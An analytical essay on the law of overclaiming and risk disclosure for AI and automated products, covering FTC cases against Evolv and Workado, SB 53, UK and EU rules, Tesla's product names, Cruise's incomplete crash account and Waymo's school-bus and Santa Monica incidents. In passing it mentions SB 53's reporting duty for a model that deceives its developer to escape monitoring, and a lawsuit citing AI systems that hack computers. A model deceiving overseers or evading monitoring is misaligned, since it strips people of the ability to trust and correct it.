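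The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity and got a false alarm rate of 50%. If that means the scanner flagged half of the people without weapons, a school of 1,000 students would have about 500 false alarms each morning, and staff would be searching bags much as they would with a metal detector. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 stadium test in which the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time.

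Evolv promised that its scanner would detect weapons and ignore harmless items, and either claim might have been defensible alone. A scanner can detect every weapon by sounding an alarm for everybody, or ignore every water bottle by never sounding one. The product's value depended on doing both at the same setting, so a school could have learned very little from a detection rate without the matching false alarm rate.

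The lawsuit also concerned the source of Evolv's evidence. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the allegation that Evolv advertised a sports-security center's report as validation by a "fully independent third party", even though Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report. A buyer who learned this would have less reason to trust the results, even if every number in them were correct.

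Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge approved the order on 5 December 2024. According to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, testing or its use of AI, including by implication or through a product name, only if they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. The name matters because, according to the complaint as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, Evolv insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector, although it could detect only metal.

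Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but the order included no fine and no refunds. Schools could not cancel if they had run a pilot for at least 30 days before buying or had bought 15 or more units. The order gives no reason for these exclusions, but perhaps the FTC thought these schools had relied less on the advertising. Ferguson supported the right to cancel but thought it was on "the very edge" of the FTC's authority, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the agency can't obtain money for past violations through this kind of lawsuit. A first overclaim can therefore cost a company little in an FTC case.

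### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale, sold software that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company had no competent evidence for this claim, and the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In testing, the software was about 53% accurate on non-academic text written by AI, little better than chance.

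The fault is similar to that of the hypothetical extubation system that was moved from London to Tokyo. A high score on essays might well be accurate, but Workado used it to sell the model to people who didn't write essays.

The FTC approved the final order 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado must have evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC. The version the FTC published for comment also required the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, and required the evidence to be sufficient in "timeliness" as well as quantity and quality. The timeliness requirement suits AI because models change so often.

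Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They still show what the FTC regards as an overclaim. The FTC has pursued AI companies under both parties, and its commissioners voted unanimously for the Evolv case under President Biden and for the Workado order under President Trump. States have similar laws, and Texas used its own to reach a settlement with Pieces, which sells AI for clinical notes.

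### Rules written for AI and automation

Under general consumer law, a regulator must establish case by case what an audience understood a message to mean. Some newer laws instead cover particular words or risks.

California has banned misleading names for partial driving automation features since January 2023. Under section 24011.5 of its Vehicle Code, manufacturers and dealers may not name or market such a feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car is autonomous, or that the feature does something it doesn't do. They must also give buyers of new cars a separate notice describing the feature's functions and limitations. The state's ruling on Tesla's marketing, described in the next section, concerned such names.

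Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. CCAV's *Automated vehicles*, a 2025 consultation by the British government's self-driving unit, explains both. The first is using certain terms to sell a vehicle that the government has not approved as self-driving. The proposed terms include "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless" and "autonomous driving". The second is using any promotional message, whatever its wording, that is likely to confuse drivers into thinking an unapproved vehicle can drive itself. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine, and directors can be personally liable.

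The rule on protected terms is unusually strict. A company would commit the offence by calling an unapproved car "self-driving under human supervision", or by advertising on television that it had applied for approval for the car to drive itself, even if that were true. CCAV reasons that viewers don't absorb the exact meaning of an advertisement and may remember only the association with self-driving. That fits the results with AutonoDrive. Both offences apply only to messages aimed at people who might use the vehicle on the road, so they don't cover what a company tells its investors.

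Neither offence was in force when the consultation opened in June 2025, and the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. China moved faster, barring carmakers in 2025 from advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" after three students died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car. Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro".

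California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers the developers of the most capable AI models. It bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. A false claim about how a chatbot treats one suicidal user would fall outside this ban, though consumer law could still apply.

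SB 53 exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Lawmakers added that exemption during drafting and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A million dollars is a small sum for these companies. Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether a statement about catastrophic risk is false, because the company holds most of the evidence. The law's whistleblower protections may therefore matter more than the fine. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees of large developers can report misleading statements about their company's published safety framework.

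The European Union's AI Act regulates what developers must do, what they must disclose, and what they must not say. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, Article 9 requires the developer to reduce risks until it can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Medical device manufacturers already follow essentially the same procedure. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people. The instructions go to the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer, and not necessarily to the patient or job applicant. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to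 16 months.

### Wording, evidence or belief

These laws locate the wrong in different places, and a statement that satisfies one can violate another.

| Rule | What the company does wrong | Is a true statement always safe? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, deception | Gives reasonable consumers a false impression about something that matters to them | No, if the message as a whole misleads |
| FTC, substantiation | States a fact without already holding evidence for it | No, if the evidence came later |
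| California, names for partial automation | Uses language that would make a reasonable person overestimate the feature | No, if the name misleads |
| UK, protected terms | Uses a listed term to sell an unapproved vehicle | No, even if every word is accurate |
| UK, confusion | Promotes something in a way likely to make drivers think an unapproved vehicle drives itself | No, if it confuses them |
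| SB 53 | Makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | No, if it misleads, though reasonable statements in good faith are exempt |
| EU AI Act | Leaves required information out of the instructions, or fails to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level | No, if required information is missing |

A ban on particular words is easy to enforce, because checking whether an advertisement contains "driverless" doesn't require a survey. But it also prohibits some harmless statements and allows some harmful ones. "Autopilot", the name that misled the most drivers in the American telephone survey, was not on the proposed British list. CCAV thought the name might be used without misleading anyone, and left it to the confusion offence. Combining a ban on a few words with a general rule about false impressions seems better than using either alone.

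Laws that punish missing evidence can treat a safety claim differently from laws that punish false statements. A developer that publishes a claim without evidence violates the FTC's substantiation rule, even if the claim turns out to be true. SB 53 might not apply to that developer unless the statement misled people about how much testing supported it. If a developer tests carefully but its claim turns out to be false, it has met the substantiation rule and would not be penalized under SB 53, though the FTC could still challenge the claim as false.

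Exempting careful developers makes sense for rare and catastrophic harms. No developer can prove that its model will never contribute to a disaster, and if every mistaken estimate were illegal, prudent developers would publish none. The FTC's approach seems right for ordinary products, because a company that sells note-writing software can count errors before it advertises an error rate.

### Whether candour creates liability

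Company lawyers often argue that the safest thing to say about residual risk is nothing, and the strictness of these rules supports their argument. If the note-writing company publishes its 20 harmful errors and one of them later injures a patient, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the report, because American courts admit a company's statements as evidence against it. The report would help prove that the company knew about the danger, while a rival that never counted its errors would have no such document.

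Ignorance is a weak defence, however. American product-liability law generally requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about, if a reasonable warning could have reduced the harm. Courts are still working out when software counts as a product. A company that sold medical software without checking its error rate would have to explain why it hadn't checked. Publishing the rate is evidence that the company knew about the errors, but also that it gave the warning it owed.

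A good warning can defeat a claim that the company failed to warn, and it can shift part of the fault to a user who ignored it. But it usually doesn't excuse a danger that the company could reasonably have designed out. The medical-device standard makes disclosure the last step for the same reason. In federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a warning that a company added after an accident to prove that the product was defective beforehand, so a company that discovers a new problem has less reason to keep quiet than its managers might think.

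A company can also undo a warning with its own advertising. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court accepted that a drug company's heavy promotion of an antibiotic could cancel out the printed warnings it had given to doctors. Robertson (2024) makes a similar argument about partly automated cars in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*. She thinks carmakers are probably wrong, under current law, to claim that drivers are fully responsible for crashes because they have to supervise the car. She argues that carmakers have worked hard to win drivers' trust, and that a driver who trusts the car may not be able to take over in time. In her view, the carmaker would often be primarily liable, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's share of the fault. She also recommends that customers sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a manufacturer overstates what its cars can do, so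 that the overclaim costs it money before anyone is injured.

So far, then, the law rewards specific and consistent warnings more than the objection suggests. A lawsuit from November 2026 tests a harder case, in which companies warned that their technology might be catastrophic and kept building it. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, and asked the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who predicted in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It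 also cites Anthropic's filing for its share offering, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Although this looks like what the lawyers feared, the plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of misleading anyone with these warnings. They write that the defendants "are not wrong" and that independent experts support them. Their objection is to the companies' conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building systems that improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, adds that they point to documented cyberattacks by AI systems. The plaintiffs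 could have brought much the same case using only those incidents and outside experts, but the leaders' words make the case more vivid and the danger harder for the companies to dismiss as fanciful.

No court had ruled on the case by 13 November, so it is not yet clear how much legal weight the quotations will carry. Even a victory for the plaintiffs would be little guide to how a court would treat a company that publishes an error rate for medical notes. Altman's remark is closer to a prediction than to a disclosure of residual risk, because it gave no product, setting or rate, and no user could act on it.

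### The legal risk of silence and denial

Companies have also been sued over their reassurances. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which is similar to what the nonprofits want. OpenAI therefore faces one suit that quotes its leader's warnings and another that attacks its reassurances. These are also allegations, but replacing warnings with more reassurance would not have prevented the incidents or the suit by Florida's attorney general. The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

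The law often requires companies to disclose risks. The FTC's list of deceptive practices includes selling hazardous or systematically defective products without adequate disclosure. Anthropic's warning about insurance appeared in a document that American law requires to describe the main risks to investors, who can sue if the company leaves out an important one. SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025).

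SB 53 could still discourage developers from voluntarily disclosing risks, since a developer that never mentions catastrophic risk can't make a false statement about it. Readers debated this in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One argued that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also forces developers to publish enough detail, which it probably does. That seems right, and it applies beyond SB 53. A penalty for false statements works best alongside a duty to make some statement, as in the EU's rules on instructions for use, because otherwise the companies that disclose the most take most of the legal risk.

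Nobody seems to have compared how often candid and silent AI companies lose in court, so the size of that risk is unknown. Secrecy protects a company less than it may appear to, because plaintiffs in American lawsuits can demand internal documents. If the note-writing company had kept a count of its harmful errors secret, the patient's lawyer could still obtain the count and any emails about whether to publish it.

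## Autonomous driving cases: Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

Officials and courts have examined what three companies said about automated driving. California's case against Tesla's product names did not depend on any crash. Cruise lost its permits after it left out the worst part of a crash in its account to officials. Waymo publishes far more safety data than the other two, and since October 2025 federal agencies have been investigating how its cars behave around children.

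### Tesla's product names

From May 2021, Tesla marketed driver assistance on its website under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also said the system was designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against the company in November 2023. An administrative judge heard it over five days in July 2025, and the DMV adopted her findings that December. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) states that cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published the advertisements or at the time of the decision.

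The judge thought a reasonable buyer would wrongly expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without a person's constant attention. The name "Autopilot" was vaguer, but according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*, she placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

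At a 2024 hearing, Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to its many notices that drivers must supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" referred to the future, meaning that the cars would drive themselves after software updates, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports. Tesla did give those notices, but the AutonoDrive experiment suggests that a warning can't always correct the impression that a name creates. The argument about the future is weaker, because a buyer who understood "capability" that way would still have been paying for something that Tesla did not know it could deliver. The website's sentence about trips also described the system's design without saying that the design was unfinished.

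Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. Electrek treats this argument as brazen. It has some force as a case for a lighter penalty, since a company that uses a name openly for years may reasonably conclude that the regulator accepts it, but the DMV's silence told buyers nothing about the cars.

After the decision, Tesla responded that no customer had come forward to say there was a problem. A lack of complaints would not be a defence under the FTC's test for deception, and it is poor evidence that nobody was misled. A driver who wrongly believes that her car will brake for a stopped truck has no reason to complain until the car fails to brake. Some customers had in fact complained, and four months before the decision a federal judge in California had allowed buyers of Full Self-Driving to sue Tesla as a group over its claims.

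The penalty was mild. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days each. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in marketing in the state (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026), so Tesla never had to stop selling cars there. That was nearly five years after the wording at issue first appeared. The case would probably not deter a company considering a similar name.

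Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted the change. The new name is more accurate, but "Full Self-Driving" still contradicts "Supervised", and the larger claim comes first. Britain's planned rules on protected terms would bar Tesla from using the new name for an unapproved car.

Tesla may have had more than one reason to withdraw "Autopilot". In January 2026, it dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment of $8,000 and made it a subscription at $99 a month. The switch to a subscription fell on the day of the DMV's deadline, and Electrek suspects that Tesla reorganized its business around the order. The timing fits, but dropping the free product also gave owners a reason to pay for Full Self-Driving.

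### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone.

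The jury had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Although it did not have to decide whether Tesla's marketing was deceptive, the plaintiffs used Elon Musk's past statements about autonomy to argue that Tesla had taught drivers to expect too much. McGee said he had trusted the technology too much and had believed it would brake if it detected something in front of the car. Promotion mattered in the same way in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis*, where it could cancel out printed warnings.

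Tesla evidently thought these statements had hurt it. Andrew Hawkins reports in *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict* that the company asked for the verdict to be thrown out, arguing that the plaintiffs should not have been allowed to bring up the statements. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

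But a losing party will object to whatever it can, and jurors don't explain their reasons, so nobody can say how much of the $243 million is due to marketing. The jurors had at least two other reasons to be angry with Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and they accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the crash. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

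Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back automotive safety. It argued that lawyers had invented a story blaming the car when the driver, McGee, had accepted responsibility from the first day. McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury gave him the larger share of the fault, which fits the finding by Awad and colleagues that people blame the driver more than the car when both make a mistake.

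The appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would in effect require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that $200 million has no legal basis when the driver was mainly responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The driver's share of responsibility does not settle whether punitive damages are justified, because a company can be a minor cause of one crash and still have behaved recklessly towards everyone who bought its cars. Whether Tesla did so is a fair question for the appeal, and the old statements about autonomy could matter most on that question.

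The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. A month earlier, Florida had sued OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT. The legal questions are different, but a company can't predict from either case alone how strictly the same officials will treat its own claims.

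### Cruise's crash and its account of the crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was one of the first companies to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. In July 2023 it ran full-page newspaper ads headed "Humans are terrible drivers" and reported that its cars had been in fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. In August, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to a request from the Department of Motor Vehicles to halve its fleet.

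On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told journalists that a human driver had hit the woman first and that its own car had braked hard. Both statements were true, but they left out that the car had then dragged her, which was the part Cruise's software was most clearly responsible for. They were an overclaim because anyone who heard them would have concluded that the software had done about as well as it could.

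Cruise met officials from several agencies the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that nobody mentioned any further movement, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had planned to let the video "speak for itself". In some meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

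Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them, though Cruise was paying for the investigation. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission concerned a written report to NHTSA, not the meetings, so both accounts can be correct. Together they suggest that the omission began in confusion and that Cruise repeated it in writing after having had time to correct it.

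| Date | Who acted | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | The cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| June 2024 | Public Utilities Commission | Penalty of $112,500 | Cruise withheld information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Penalty of $1.5 million | Cruise's crash reports left out the dragging |
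| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | Fine of $500,000, with prosecution deferred | Cruise filed a false report |
| December 2024 | General Motors | Stopped funding the robotaxi service | The time and money needed to expand, and growing competition |

Accounts of Cruise's end often blame the crash alone. Teoh and colleagues write that that crash and a fatal Uber crash in 2018 were "sufficient" to reduce public confidence and shut down the two companies' programs. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) puts more weight on the discrepancies regulators found in Cruise's reporting, and says they contributed to General Motors' decision.

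All three financial penalties were for what Cruise reported or failed to report, and none was for hitting or dragging anyone. They total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage, but it is hard to separate how much the crash and Cruise's reporting of it each contributed to that.

Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three weeks after the crash, and the suspension came only after the DMV had obtained the full video. The DMV learned at about the same time that the car had dragged a woman and that Cruise had not said so, and it gave both as reasons for the suspension. The timing therefore doesn't show that the DMV would have accepted the crash if Cruise had disclosed it fully.

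If Cruise had described the crash in full on 3 October, the DMV might well have suspended the permits anyway, because every car in the fleet had the same software and could have done the same thing again. Cruise recalled all 950 cars that November to change how they behave after a collision. But software can be fixed, and a regulator that trusted the company could have lifted the suspension once it had checked the new version. A company has a much harder time proving that its next report will be complete. Within three months of the crash, Cruise's chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed nine other leaders after reviewing its response.

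So the crash probably would have stopped the service for a while even with full disclosure, and the incomplete disclosure probably made the stop longer and more expensive. The Uber case is a reason not to blame the incomplete disclosure for more than that. Uber suspended its testing and later sold the program after its test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although nobody accused the company of hiding how she died. General Motors also had a financial reason to give up on robotaxis, because Cruise was losing a great deal of money before October 2023.

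The official actions in the Cruise case concerned the car's behavior and what the company said after the crash. They had little to do with Cruise's advertisement about terrible human drivers. The advertisement may have made the public less forgiving, but no evidence shows whether it did.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began to stop for these buses and then drive on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and filed with the regulator NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Because of the change, a car waiting for a school bus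 could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive past to clear the road.

Waymo's fleet averages could not have revealed this fault. It came with one release and caused no collisions, so it did not raise the crash rate. Waymo found it through its own monitoring and by analyzing an increase in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025).

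That month, Waymo said it had improved its systems and that driving safely around children had always been one of its highest priorities, according to School Bus Fleet. It sent a further correction to all its cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing in front of it. Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that at least five came after Waymo said it had issued an update. If that update was the November correction, some of the cars may not have received it yet. Parents who heard "we have issued an update" would be unlikely to realize this.

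The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, and says that the company refused. Waymo could have avoided exposing children to the residual risk until it had checked that the correction worked, but it relied on its belief that it would. It has been more cautious with other faults. In 2026, its cars drove into flooded roads and closed freeway construction zones, and in both cases the company restricted where they could go while it worked on a remedy.

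In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars over a mistake they made around school buses. All of the cars already had the correction. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it was proud of a record showing twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That figure is fair evidence about the danger Waymo's cars pose to pedestrians in general, but it provides very little information about the danger this mistake posed to children near school buses.

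The violations continued, and the district put the total at about two dozen by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none had involved a collision and that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

An incident on 12 January shows why that comparison is hard to check. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't enforce safety rules, gives preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then prompted a remote employee in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended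 stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

This gives Waymo's claim a little support, because human drivers clearly pass stopped buses too. But to compare their rates, we would need to know how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. Peña told the Senate that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across all their cities, while the two dozen violations come from one district, so dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a meaningful rate. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks that Waymo may be about ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, but he doesn't show his calculation there, and neither his estimate nor Waymo's claim is much use without the underlying figures.

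In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the remedy. The recall may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks and there have been up to four times as many school weeks since. Even if 60% of the incidents came after the remedy, the weekly number would have fallen by more than half, while more people were looking for violations. The remedy may also have fixed the fault Waymo described but left others, such as the wrong answer from Michigan.

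Waymo's school bus problem continued after the company reported the remedy complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo now says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, though a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and write it up, and the first incident in Waymo's chronology did not lead to one.

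### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the street from behind an SUV. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo told NHTSA the same day and published an account five days later. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before "contact". According to the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo says the difference demonstrates the "material safety benefit" of its technology.

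The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a collision at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. If the model is right, quick braking may have spared the child a serious injury.

The model only starts when the child appears. It puts an imaginary human driver in the same place at the same speed and compares that driver's reactions with the car's. Koopman objects that a careful driver would already have been more cautious, because children often run out from between cars at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records.

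Rough arithmetic supports him. With steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph gives 289 − 36 = 253, while stopping completely from 15 mph gives only 225. So if the Waymo had been going 2 mph slower and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before it reached her. By the same calculation, an ordinary driver travelling at 25 mph, the legal limit at that spot, would have hit her at 19 mph or more even with Waymo's reaction time.

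All these comparisons are honest, but Waymo chose the one that shows only its greatest strength. It also left out the facts that would have led a reader to think about speed, and its account doesn't mention a school. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) places the crash within two blocks of one at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) adds that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and that the crash happened about 40 feet beyond a stretch with a 15-mile-per-hour limit. Waymo's account was an overclaim by the test of whether an omitted fact would change the risk that the audience expects, though a far smaller one than Cruise's. Waymo reported the crash promptly, and the regulators had the missing facts within days.

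A single crash can't show a safety benefit, especially when the comparison is with a simulated driver. Waymo's crash statistics are good evidence of a benefit, and the company would have lost nothing by describing what happened and letting others draw conclusions. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, suggested that Waymo release the video, which would have let outsiders judge how cautious the car was.

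NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the setting, and the NTSB has its own investigation. Neither has announced a conclusion.

### Whether the statistics softened the reaction

Waymo has kept its permits and continued to grow, perhaps partly because of its published statistics. A headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions reports that the company plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars.

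The best place to look for an effect is the Senate commerce committee's February 2026 hearing, where Peña answered questions about the incidents partly with statistics. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* reports that he told senators Waymo was ten times less likely than human drivers to be in a serious-injury collision. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had called the school-bus incidents "obviously unacceptable", but he also said the evidence increasingly showed that advanced autonomous vehicles reduce crashes, and he wanted a national framework for them. The statistics seem to have helped the general case for allowing such cars on the road, but they didn't excuse the school-bus incidents, and there is no reason they should have.

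Regulators have behaved similarly. NHTSA opened its investigation of the Santa Monica crash within five days, regardless of the averages. In 2025, it had closed a 14-month investigation of 22 reports about Waymo's cars, including 17 collisions, and that decision is sometimes cited as evidence that data persuades regulators. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation*, by Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises companies, credits Waymo's recalls, thorough data analysis and open communication. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* mentions only the two recalls and the agency's own analysis. Even by the law firm's account, Waymo helped its case with information about the faults under investigation, not with a published average.

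Journalists use the averages in opposite ways. Semafor's report on the child says that Waymo's cars are statistically much safer than human drivers. Joshua Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, writes that the company "still boasts" of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes despite its failures. In Santa Monica, some people called for Waymo's suspension and some local safety advocates defended the company, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. Drive Sweden's *AV politics take center stage* says that Waymo "largely got praised" for how it handled the incidents, but that is one commentator's impression. Nobody seems to have polled the same population before and after the incidents.

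Koopman doubts that average safety statistics can persuade the public. He thinks people will judge robotaxis crash by crash, asking each time whether a careful person would have done better. If he is right, statistics will protect a company in the long run only if its individual crashes also look forgivable. The experiments on blame give his view some support, because participants blamed machines for failing at things they expected machines to do well.

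### What three cases can say about cause

The outcomes at Cruise and Waymo do not establish that candour after a crash helps a company. Cruise closed after concealing information about its crash, and Waymo grew after disclosing its own, but the cases differed in other ways. Cruise's car had dragged a badly injured woman under it, while Waymo's had left a child with minor injuries. Waymo also had a longer record and a richer owner with no plans to leave the business. Any of these differences, or luck, could account for much of the result. Waymo's Santa Monica crash might have been fatal at a slightly higher speed, and Koopman believes that the first death clearly caused by a Waymo could threaten the company's existence.

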